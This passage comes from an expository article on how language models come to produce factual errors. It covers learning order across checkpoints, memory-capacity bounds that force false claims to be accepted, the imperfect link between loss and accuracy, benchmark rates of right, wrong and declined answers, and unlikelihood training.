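| about 209 billion | OLMo | Recall about 80% of the 1,197 facts in English | Liu, Wang and colleagues |
| about 290 billion | OLMo | Recall 80% of the facts whose answer is a person's name | Hakimi and colleagues |
| at least 300 billion | OLMo 2 | Stay above chance on false beliefs | *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* |

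The tests differ in difficulty, so the gaps between rows are only rough, but grammar comes well before facts. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports the same order within a single model, Pythia-12B. Its BLiMP score levelled off early, while its score on a test of everyday world knowledge rose gradually. It also learned where "let alone" can go in a sentence long before it learned what the phrase implies, for example that someone who "couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" would find the huge one harder to lift.

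The order also holds across models trained on different data. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks. The models learned copying first, then changes of letter case, then word forms, and then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation between the orders was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. The agreement was much weaker when the researchers defined learning relative to each model's best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

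The checkpoint results support the order of the three phases, but not every detail. These studies didn't measure how confident the checkpoints were about people absent from their training data, so the finding that overconfidence and knowledge appear at the same time still rests on small models and invented biographies. The leading labs don't publish checkpoints of their largest models, so the evidence about those models is indirect. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash for stock-index closing values, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When a subject was poorly covered on the web, the models could neither state nor recognise the right answer. With more coverage they could recognise it, and with still more they could state it.

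### A model that stopped early

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier print what OLMo 2 wrote at ten stages of training after the prompt "Are you". At 1 billion tokens, the output is a jumble of common words, including "of a of her, you need your these you". At 3 billion, most phrases are grammatical but the sentences wander. By 13 billion, the model tells a coherent anecdote that begins "A few years ago when I was doing some consulting", and at 30 billion it starts a set of numbered instructions for a Google email service. The samples show that a model can adopt the voice of a consultant or a technical guide when it would have read few specific facts more than once or twice. They don't test knowledge, because the prompt was only two words.

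Hakimi and colleagues found that, for questions whose answer is a person, the right name was often among OLMo's ten most probable candidates well before it came first. This suggests that a model using greedy decoding at that stage would often name the wrong person, but someone of a plausible kind. They think people's names take longer to learn than places because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places, so the right name competes with more candidates.

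Stopping training earlier would therefore not make a model more truthful. In the synthetic experiment, a model stopped during the stall would not be overconfident, but it would still name an employer every time, almost always the wrong one. A model stopped a little later would answer some questions correctly, but it would also give confident false answers, in the same style, about people who were not in its training data.

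Training longer helps mainly with facts that the corpus repeats. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that OLMo's recall in English hardly improved between 209 billion and 1.7 trillion tokens. At 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.93. Predicting that OLMo would recall an English fact if at least 108 documents mentioned its subject and answer together was right 82% of the time. If the corpus mentions Ines Varga's birthday once, even a fully trained model is still at an early stage of learning it, although the model has been able to write the sentence around it since about its first 13 billion tokens.

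## Limited memory and false claims accepted as facts

A model can get a birthday wrong even when the right date appeared many times in its training text, because its parameters can't hold everything in that text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The model takes up about 32 gigabytes and the text about 7 terabytes, more than 200 times as much.

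Researchers often describe a language model as a *lossy compressor* of its training text. A standard technique called arithmetic coding makes this comparison exact. It uses a model's probabilities to compress any text into about as many bits as the model's total log loss on that text, so lower log loss means better compression. Someone with both the model and the compressed file can recover the text exactly. A chatbot has only the model, so where the parameters did not keep a detail, it writes a likely one instead.

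### New sentences, true and false

A network saves memory by storing what many sentences have in common, which also lets it write sentences that are not in its training data. Wong (2025), in *'Generalization is hallucination' through the lens of tensor completions*, calls such a sentence an *artifact* if the model gives it a high probability. Some artifacts are true and others are false. In Wong's example, a model that has learned about two pairs of siblings may state that Jack from one pair and John from the other are siblings. The training data do not rule this out unless they include a statement that the two are not siblings.

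Wong trained tiny models on random sets of three-token sentences and found 5 to 20 times as many artifacts as training sentences. In a second experiment, 165 models of different sizes learned the same 29 sentences. Smaller models produced more artifacts, but even the largest produced more than ten times as many artifacts as training sentences. Because the sentences were random, the counts don't show what share of artifacts would be true in real language. The trend also may not hold for large models.

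The slogan "generalisation is hallucination" sums up this idea, but it is "vacuously true", as Wong puts it, if both words just mean predicting something outside the training set. A correct sum of two new numbers would then count as a hallucination, and the slogan would not explain why models invent birthdays more often than spellings. A stronger claim is that a model with limited memory must accept some falsehoods to recognise all the facts it has read.

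### Recognising facts with too little memory

Guo and Li (2026) prove a version of this stronger claim in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They start with a very large set of plausible claims, of which a small random subset is true. The training data includes every true claim, and the model must then classify a given claim as true or false. All claims outside the subset count as false, an assumption known as a *closed world*. The model therefore never has to guess about facts missing from its training data, so any errors come from limited memory.

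Birthdays show how such errors arise. Storing one birthday exactly takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. A model with only 3 bits per person can divide the year into eight groups of about 46 dates and store which group contains the birthday. It then always accepts the right date and rejects seven out of eight wrong dates, but it also accepts about 45 wrong dates for each person. Each additional bit roughly halves that number. A *Bloom filter*, which programmers use to check quickly whether an item is in a large set, works similarly. It recognises every member but also accepts a few items that don't belong.

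Guo and Li generalise this to models that give each claim a score between 0 and 1. They prove that, when facts are rare among the plausible claims, the memory needed per fact is at least

KL(scores of facts ‖ scores of false claims)

where the KL divergence is in bits and takes its smallest value among all score distributions that keep the errors within chosen limits. They also prove that some method comes as close to this minimum as one likes. If the model had stored nothing, facts would get the same scores as false claims. The divergence measures how much information it takes to give them different scores. In the birthday example, the model accepts every right date and one wrong date in eight, so the divergence is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

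The result becomes more specific when log loss judges the scores. The loss is −ln x for a true claim with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a false one. Guo and Li prove that only one arrangement makes the best use of a limited memory:

- Every fact gets the same score x.
- A share q of the false claims also gets x.
- All other false claims get a score of 0.

With m bits per fact, q is 2⁻ᵐ, however training weights the two kinds of error. The table compares this arrangement with two alternatives for a model with 3 bits per fact, assuming training weights the average loss on facts and the average loss on false claims equally.

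| Use of the memory | Loss on facts (nats) | Loss on false claims (nats) | Total | False claims that share the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts score 0.89, and so does one false claim in eight | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 12.5% |
| Half the facts score 0.99, and the rest score 0.33 like nearly all false claims | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.4% |
| Everything scores 0.5, and the memory stays unused | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 100% |

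A model that forgot half the facts would recognise the other half much more reliably than one that kept them all, with about one-thirtieth as many false claims among its top scores. Its loss would still be two and a half times as high, mainly because it would give the forgotten facts low scores. Log loss therefore favours recognising every fact, even though the model then accepts many falsehoods too.

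In the best arrangement, a developer can't filter out the falsehoods by accepting only claims above some cut-off. A cut-off below 0.89 lets in the same false claims, and one above it rejects all the facts.

### Random strings, IDs and book numbers

To test the prediction, Guo and Li declared 15,145 random 15-letter strings true and trained small transformers to tell them from other random strings. The models had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters, so even the largest had only about two parameters per fact. When a model's scores for the facts clustered at a high value, a visible share of the false strings clustered there too. The scores carried about 12% more information per fact than the theoretical minimum for the same losses, so training came close to the best arrangement. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter.

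In a variant with about 330 false strings for every true one, the minimum memory for the observed losses was 1.6 bits per fact, which corresponds to accepting about a third of the false strings. Giving the facts four times as much weight in training lowered the minimum to 1.3 bits, which corresponds to accepting about 40% of the false strings. Pushing a model to recall more facts made it hallucinate more, and Guo and Li recommend putting more weight on rejecting false claims. The results matched the theory less well when 30% of the strings were true, with an excess of 40% instead of 12%.

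Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters. They froze its weights and trained only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, on 10,000 true items. The items were random 13-digit IDs in one version and real ISBNs (book numbers) in another, where each false ISBN had a realistic prefix and a valid check digit. Across twelve runs, the information in the scores exceeded the theoretical minimum by 14–22%. Pretraining made learning faster but did not measurably improve the trade-off, since random IDs and real ISBNs gave the same result. In one of the ISBN runs, the model stored 3.4 bits per fact. At that level, a model that accepts every true ISBN must also accept at least 9% of the false ones.

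### Rules and facts share the same memory

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, extend the argument; the Guo in both papers is the same person. They measure memory in nats and ask how many false claims a model must accept if it stores R nats per fact and accepts a share α of the true ones. When facts are rare, the share β of false claims that it accepts satisfies

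β ≥ exp(−(R + h(α)) / α), where h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α)

With perfect recall, α is 1 and the bound is e⁻ᴿ. At 5 nats per fact, at least 0.67% of false claims pass as facts. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so about 2.5 of them pass for every right one. To get below one wrong date per person, the model needs to store ln 364, or about 5.9 nats, per person. This is almost exactly the log loss on a birthday the model doesn't know, so it needs to store about as much information as the date contains.

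The same formula gives the price of perfect recall. These are the values for 5 nats per fact:

| Right dates the model accepts | Wrong dates it must accept | Number per person |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.27% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 0.10% | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.001% | 0.004 |

Declining to give a birthday for one person in ten reduces wrong dates as much as 0.9 extra nats of memory per person. With the same memory, a model that declined to answer questions about half the people could almost eliminate hallucinations, although its share of false claims would never reach zero.

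The figures in the table are approximate for birthdays. The bound is exact only in the limit of ever rarer facts, and it ignores that everyone has exactly one birthday. A scheme that uses this could divide the year into 148 groups of about 2.5 dates and store each person's group in 5 nats. The stored group contains the right date, so only about 1.5 wrong dates pass.

Xu and colleagues then add rules to the facts and show that the information a model retains about its training data divides into three parts: the rules, the arbitrary facts, and a record of which examples were in the training set. If the total is fixed, whatever goes to rules is unavailable for facts. For example, a model with 5,900 nats to store 1,000 birthdays can keep the number of wrong dates to about one per person. If it also has to learn rules that take 900 nats, it still has to memorise the birthdays but has only 5 nats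 per person left, and the formula gives 2.5 wrong dates again.

They tested this on transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters, trained with next-token prediction. The training text contained arbitrary facts, such as who someone's father is, and facts that follow from rules, such as that a father's mother is a grandmother. With the number of training facts held constant, models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false claims than models of the same size that had to learn 16 or 256. Larger models accepted fewer false claims. The cut-off for accepting a claim was the lowest probability the model gave to any true statement, so one badly learned fact could let many false claims pass. The experiment didn't measure how much information the rules or facts contained, so it supports the theory only qualitatively.

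In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained a model with about 6,000 parameters on 50 capital cities alone, and it learned them all. When the training data also included single-digit addition and subtraction, the model got only 87.6% of the capitals right, and its arithmetic accuracy fell from 98% to between 95% and 97%. Models with about 22,000 parameters or more still got all 50 capitals right.

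### Where the argument is weaker

The facts in these proofs have no pattern, but real facts often do. A Hungarian surname makes a birthplace in Hungary more likely, so a model needs less memory to store that birthplace than one that could be anywhere. The proofs apply best to birthdays, phone numbers and references, where knowing one barely helps a model predict another.

The closed-world assumption is also unrealistic, because many true claims appear nowhere in a model's training text. A system that rejected everything it had not memorised would reject Ines Varga's real birthday along with the 364 wrong ones. Guo and Li chose the assumption to make the task easier, so errors in their set-up are stronger evidence that limited memory alone can cause errors. Both papers point out that a model is no longer limited by the memory in its parameters if it looks facts up in an external source.

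Whether false claims get high confidence depends on how training weighs them against facts. The model with 3 bits per birthday accepts the right date and about 45 wrong ones. If training showed it all 365 dates for each person equally often, the best shared score for the accepted dates would be about 2%, which matches each date's chance of being right. The score rises to 89% only when training gives the one true date as much weight as all the false ones together. In either case the model can't tell the right date from the wrong ones it accepts, but at 2% it would not be confident in any of them.

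A further gap is that the log loss in this theorem is not quite the one that base models train on. Guo and Li train on claims with labels, including false claims, whereas next-token training shows the model only text. Consider a next-token model that has 5 nats per person for birthdays and has to give a date whenever someone asks. It could use them in two ways:

| What the model stores | Average log loss | Right answers when it draws a date |
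|---|---|---|
| For everyone, a group of about 2.5 dates | 0.90 nats | 41% |
| The exact date for 85% of people, nothing for the others | 0.90 nats | 85% |

The calculation ignores the memory needed to keep track of which people the model knows. Under that simplification, next-token loss is the same whether the model remembers something about everyone or forgets some people completely. A base model still makes up dates for the people it has forgotten, because it abstains only as often as writers do.

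Differences in frequency favour storing common facts and skipping rare ones. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) compares this to the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit into a bag. In that study, models trained on a mixture of biographies and other text memorised very few biographies when the share of biographies was below a certain threshold, even after long training. Above the threshold, they quickly memorised more. Limited memory can therefore make a next-token model drop a whole class of facts, whereas in Guo and Li's arrangement the model half-recognises them all.

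### How much a model can store

All these bounds depend on the memory a model devotes to facts, which is hard to measure. Morris and colleagues estimated a model's total memory capacity by training GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The researchers counted the memorised bits by measuring how much training shortened the sequences' compressed length. As they added data, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the extra precision held no additional data.

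At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 3.4 billion birthdays if it stored nothing else. But it trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves one bit for every 520 tokens, and most of its memory goes to language and other patterns. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real text, models memorised passages until their capacity was full. With more training text, the models memorised less of it and learned more reusable patterns.

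Other estimates differ considerably. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the method of Morris and colleagues to a different family of transformers and finds about 0.78 bits per parameter. The adapters in Guo and Li's experiments stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter, about a tenth as much as their models trained from scratch. But *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits for an adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B and describes this as a lower bound. Its method gave a reading of zero for some smaller models because no training sequence's code length fell below the 704 bits each random sequence contained. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, training on the largest dataset reduced the code length of new random sequences only from 1,068 bits to about 840 in the time allowed. A low reading can therefore mean that training was too short rather than that the memory was full.

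Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that short training and poor tuning made earlier estimates of transformers' storage capacity too low. They cite a result in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after reading each fact 1,000 times but only 1 bit after 100 readings. In their own experiments, models could read each fact up to 40,000 times. The facts were random combinations in the form "Paris, capital of, France", and the researchers looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn all of them. The required width grew only logarithmically with the number of facts, which ranged from 45 to 49,920. Adding layers helped less, as capacity grew more slowly than depth. When the facts followed rules, such as relations that hold in both directions, the models could store more.

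The model needed more memory than this suggests, because the vocabulary table also grew with the number of facts, and Basareh and colleagues count its parameters separately. Random facts take up a certain number of bits wherever they are stored, so much of the information must be in that table. The experiment also repeated each fact far more often than a rare fact is repeated on the web. In an experiment by Pan and colleagues that Guo and Li cite, a model with about 253 million parameters trained on 400,000 invented profiles and reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times. That is more than 600 parameters per profile, so the model probably had enough memory but too little repetition to learn the facts. For the rarest facts in real text, it may be impossible to tell whether errors come from too little memory or too little repetition.

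*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references. Recall rose with the number of parameters and with how often the topic appeared in the training data. Below a certain level, models mostly invented references that followed a template. Above it, recall improved steadily until it levelled off. Larger models did better mainly on less-cited work. For 16 of the models, model size and topic frequency explained about 60% of the variation in recall.

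The link between parameter count and factual recall is regular enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses recall to estimate how many parameters closed models have. It also cites an estimate that a model trained on 100 passes through Wikidata, a free database of facts, would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all of it. Basareh and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, because recall in that study kept improving for up to 1,000 passes.

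### Removing facts so that more fit

If a model's memory is too small for all the facts in its training text, training it on fewer facts may make it more accurate. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) prove in *Cram Less to Fit More* that whenever the training data contain more factual information than a model can store, its accuracy on facts falls below what its memory would allow. The shortfall is worse when a few facts are very common and most are rare. The example of 5 nats per birthday shows how a shortfall can arise, since storing exact dates for fewer people gave twice as many right answers with the same memory.

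Ye and colleagues remove facts from the training data using only the model's own loss, with no list of which facts matter. The method skips facts that take up space but that the model fails to learn, and gives more weight to rare facts the model can learn. They trained GPT2-Small, which has 110 million parameters, from scratch on Wikipedia text with labelled facts. With the pruned data, it memorised 1.3 times as many facts as with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text. Its general language ability did not suffer.

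These results measure how many facts a model gets right, not how often it declines to answer about the rest. Pruning alone turns some half-remembered answers into pure guesses. But it also gives developers a list of the facts they removed, which they could use in post-training to teach the model to say "I don't know" about those facts. Ye and colleagues did not report testing this.

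## Whether lower loss means fewer factual errors

A model's right and wrong answers can change independently, so whether lower loss reduces factual errors depends partly on how one counts them.

### Right answers, wrong answers and false claims

An assistant might get 40 of 100 factual questions right, get 30 wrong, and decline the other 30. A successor with lower loss might get 55 right, get 30 wrong, and decline 15. Accuracy would rise by 15 points, but users would still receive 30 false answers.

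Factual errors in longer texts can be measured by the share of claims that are false or by the number of false claims, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose one model writes a biography with ten claims, four of them false, and a model with lower loss writes one with twenty claims, six of them false. The share of false claims falls from 40% to 30%, but the number rises from four to six.

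A base model declines to answer about as often as writers do in its training text, whatever it knows, so each right answer it learns usually replaces a wrong one. Post-training changes how often the model declines, so more right answers no longer reliably mean fewer wrong ones. Most research on loss has counted only right answers, which makes it a better guide to errors in base models than in chatbots.

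### Models trained on the same text

The best evidence that lower loss helps comes from models that read the same text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 model checkpoints. For each one, they measured the loss on ordinary text and the loss on the correct answers to nine multiple-choice tests of common sense, science and general knowledge. The two losses followed a curve of the form

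test loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach on the text and on the tests, respectively. The researchers fitted the constants K and κ to the checkpoints.

Changing the model's size or optimiser barely moved the curve relating loss to test scores. Changing the tokenizer or replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, moved it only slightly. Changing the training text moved it a lot, and even removing duplicate documents had a visible effect. Two models with the same loss should therefore do about equally well on the tests if they were trained on the same text, but equal loss guarantees much less if the text differed.

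*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a similar pattern for trivia questions. Its models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. At the same training loss, models of different sizes had the same accuracy on TriviaQA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, all three scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

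Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the *perplexity–capability correspondence* and use it to compare network designs with little compute. In the two versions of the transformer they checked, accuracy on several easy tests followed the same trend with loss. They warn that the correspondence stops holding when the training data change.

None of these studies counted false answers. Lower loss on the correct answers doesn't even guarantee more correct answers. One of the Mamba models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained never did better than chance on a set of difficult science questions, although its loss on the correct answers followed the same kind of curve as on the other tests.

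### Similar perplexity, different facts

Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, compared 17 models from three families, which were trained on different mixtures of text. They took sentences from Wikipedia and used another model, InstructGPT, to write three false versions of each. One false version changed the date of a judge's appointment as Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu from 1985 to 1987. A model gets an item right if it gives the true sentence a higher average log-probability per token than any of the false ones, so guessing would score 25%.

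Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, and the best reached 58%. Lower perplexity on Wikipedia usually went with higher accuracy too, but these two pairs were exceptions:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on Wikipedia | True sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 9.0 | 46.3% |
| OPT | 2.7 billion | 10.1 | 46.6% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 7.4 | 53.5% |
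| OPT | 66 billion | 7.6 | 57.7% |

The smaller GPT-Neo model had a loss 0.12 nats per token lower than the OPT model of the same size, yet it was no better at picking the true sentence. GPT-J and the largest OPT model differed in loss by only 0.03 nats, and the one with the higher loss was clearly better at facts.

Muhlgay and colleagues then had GPT-J and the largest OPT model continue Wikipedia passages from just before the point where the true and false versions diverged. They collected 1,200 continuations, discarded some unusable ones, and judged the rest by hand. More than half never mentioned the fact in question. Among those that did, 24.8% of GPT-J's were true, compared with 38.8% of OPT's.

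By a rough calculation from these figures, GPT-J stated the fact correctly in about 10 of every 100 continuations and wrongly in about 30, while OPT stated it correctly in about 18 and wrongly in about 28. This assumes that continuations leaving the fact out were equally common on easy and hard examples. OPT produced nearly twice as many true statements but almost as many false ones, because it mentioned the fact more often.

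Muhlgay and colleagues attribute the differences between families to their training data. The OPT models did best on news articles, and the GPT-Neo family, which includes GPT-J, did best on Wikipedia. In another test, the researchers put relevant Wikipedia passages in front of the text. This raised accuracy for every model they tried it on, but by a smaller proportion than earlier research had found perplexity to improve.

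### More computing and more facts

Ordinary text mixes facts with everything else, so it is hard to know which facts a model has read. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training models only on facts. Each fact had a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song. The models had 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and the two main training sets contained about 6.5 million and 65 million facts. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if the training set didn't contain it for that subject and relation.

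On both sets, larger models that trained for longer hallucinated less about the facts they had read. But models of the same size that trained for the same number of passes hallucinated more on the larger set, because they had ten times as many facts to store. Their loss was also higher, so loss and errors moved together. The result does contradict the common assumption that more training data always helps. More data normally lowers the loss because text repeats itself, but this training set stated each fact only once, and most facts gave no clue to the others.

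Other results separate loss from errors:

- Models needed at least 20 passes through the data to get close to their lowest hallucination rate on facts they had read. On facts they hadn't read, no model hallucinated less than half the time, and the rate eventually rose with longer training.
- For two of the models on the smaller set, the hallucination rate rose at points where the training loss did not.
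- The largest, longest-trained model on the smaller set hallucinated about 5% of the time on facts it had read when it sampled its answers. Greedy decoding cut this to about 1.5%, although the model, and therefore its loss, was exactly the same.

The model hallucinated less, but it also gave fewer of the right answers when a question had several, such as the tracks on an album. Hron and colleagues point out that a model can easily hallucinate less by making fewer claims.

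They also estimate that keeping hallucinations about the training facts below 5% requires a model about ten times larger than the one recommended by the usual rule for dividing computation between model size and data. That rule is designed to minimize loss on ordinary text rather than to make the model remember every fact.

### Noise that hides rare facts

*Differential privacy* is a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any one example. The training program caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise before every update. The model can still learn patterns that many examples share, but it struggles to learn a fact that only a few mention.

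Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with and without privacy. The articles included recent ones on AI and science that GPT-J could not have read before. The models then wrote articles from the titles alone, and another model split these into single claims and checked them against the real articles. The study reports the share of true claims and the average number of claims per article, from which the last two columns follow approximately:

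| Subject | Privacy | Claims that were true | Claims per article | True claims per article | False claims per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | none | 37.7% | 11.1 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| AI | weaker | 33.8% | 10.6 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| AI | stricter | 31.6% | 10.2 | 3.2 | 7.0 |
| Science | none | 56.1% | 9.8 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Science | weaker | 53.6% | 8.7 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Science | stricter | 53.5% | 8.8 | 4.7 | 4.1 |

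The private model's articles had a lower share of true claims, mainly because they contained fewer true claims. The number of false claims per article barely changed for articles on AI and fell slightly for those on science. Five graduate students who checked a sample by hand also found the private model less accurate, although their judgements of individual claims often differed from the automatic checker's.

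Ramesh and colleagues conclude that perplexity is no substitute for measuring factual accuracy. The private models often wrote text with lower perplexity than the non-private model did, but a smaller share of their claims was true. This perplexity measures how predictable the generated text was, not how well the models predicted human writing, and a model can lower it by writing bland sentences. The comparison therefore shows that predictable text isn't necessarily true, but it doesn't test whether a model that predicts human text better makes fewer errors.

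The study's training results come closer to such a test. Under the stricter privacy setting, GPT-J's training loss fell steadily during fine-tuning, but only 31.6% of its claims about AI were true afterwards, compared with 32.9% before. The drop is small enough to be chance, so the safer conclusion is that the lower loss did not improve accuracy.

A separate experiment by Ramesh and colleagues suggests why. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At the privacy levels closest to those in the main experiment, it learned none of the facts, even when they appeared 60 times per pass. Even without learning the facts, a private model fine-tuned on Wikipedia can lower its loss by learning what an encyclopaedia article looks like.

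### Why loss and factual errors come apart

Most of the loss comes from tokens that state no fact. In the earlier invented example, where one token in fifty states an unknown fact at a loss of 6 nats, learning all of those facts would lower the average loss by only 0.12 nats per token. GPT-J's lead over the largest OPT model was 0.03 nats. A model could gain the same lead if its loss on the other tokens were 0.05 nats lower on average, even if it knew 18% fewer of the facts.

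Average loss over text also weights each fact by how often it appears, whereas a test usually has one question per fact. Suppose a corpus states one famous birthday 1,000 times and 100 obscure birthdays once each. Lowering the loss on the famous date from 0.20 to 0.05 nats reduces the total loss by 150 nats, but the model already got that date right. Learning 20 of the obscure dates perfectly reduces the total loss by about 118 nats and adds 20 right answers on a test. A model that made only the first improvement would have a lower total loss than one that made only the second, but would do worse on the test.

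Loss can also fall a long way before the answers become much more accurate. If a model narrows Ines Varga's birthday from 365 equally likely dates to ten, its loss falls from 5.90 to 2.30 nats, but it still gives a wrong date nine times out of ten. Learning the exact date removes the last 2.30 nats and the remaining errors.

Whether a lower loss means fewer factual errors also depends on the text used to measure the loss. A model may predict Wikipedia well but know little about last year's news, so researchers can't use one average over a mixture of sources to rank models on each subject. Where the text itself is wrong, a model with a lower loss can even give more false answers, as the larger GPT-3 models did on TruthfulQA.

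Despite these problems, loss can still help in comparing models. Each problem is smaller when the models were trained on the same text and differ greatly in loss, as in the work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. The problems matter most when models are close in loss or were trained on different text, as is often true of the models people want to compare.

### Right and wrong answers from current models

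Chatbots with the same accuracy can give false answers at very different rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other subjects, the older models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of questions. Llama gave false answers to 30.0% and Gemma to 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer much more often.

Artificial Analysis publishes several scores for each model on AA-Omniscience. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. The net score is accuracy minus the share it answers wrongly, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. Any two of these scores determine the shares of right, wrong and missing answers.

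*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Half the questions leave out the right answer, so a model should decline those and can get at most 50% of the total right. The study reports how often each model abstained and how often it was right when it answered.

This table converts both sets of scores into approximate shares of all questions. For AA-Omniscience, the last column includes partial answers.

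| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, first version | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| AA-Omniscience, first version | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |
| Arctic science | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Arctic science | ChatGPT Astra | 17% | 14% | 69% |

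In Artificial Analysis' scores from early 2026 on the first version of AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 gave slightly more right answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its rate of wrong answers was about 15 points higher. On the later version, Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon but more than four times as many wrong ones. Carbon had the higher net score, 54 to 46, though someone who can check answers easily might still prefer Fable.

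Models that give fewer wrong answers can also give fewer right ones. ChatGPT Astra was much more reliable than ChatGPT 5.6 Sol when it answered the Arctic questions, but it declined 63% of the questions for which the right answer was available. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience v1.1, but it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, or its net score would have put it among the top three. Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest hallucination rate on the earlier version, 1%, for the tiny MiniCPM5-1B, which shows how little this rate depends on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on the test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5% in the latest version of its general index.

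Developers differ in how they handle questions their models can't answer. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic and English models, gives results on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions. Two of the three frontier models guessed on almost every question they couldn't answer correctly, whereas all six Jais 3 models usually declined such questions when they used extended reasoning. Jais 3's developers ran these tests themselves.

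When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, leading models had net scores only slightly above zero. Anthropic's models did best because they hallucinated less, while OpenAI's and xAI's relied on answering more questions correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with a score of 13, mostly through accuracy, and that only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero.

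By autumn 2026 the best score was 54, even though the new version had dropped questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score was 21 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. About 4 of those points came from more right answers and 17 from fewer wrong ones, although the change of questions makes the split uncertain.

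## Training objectives that penalise falsehood

A pretraining corpus doesn't mark its false sentences, so training gives the model no examples of what it should not write. Researchers have proposed several objectives that supply such examples. Deciding what counts as wrong is hard, and much of the early work avoided the problem by choosing errors that a program can detect without knowing any facts.

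### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, added a second term to the log loss:

loss = −log p(token that occurred) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over a set of *negative candidates* c, tokens that the model should not produce at this point, and α sets the weight of the extra term. A candidate adds nothing to this term when its probability is 0, and its contribution grows without limit as its probability approaches 1.

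The method targeted repetition. A transformer trained with log loss on Wikipedia text continued a sentence about the languages in a song by writing "Portuguese" dozens of times. With greedy decoding, 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. The researchers used words that had already appeared in the passage as negative candidates, so nobody had to label anything. In a second version, the model wrote its own continuation, and every word in a repeated four-word sequence became a negative candidate. Together, the two versions cut repeats to 5.8%, while perplexity rose from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowd workers preferred the new model's text to the original model's in 82% of comparisons.

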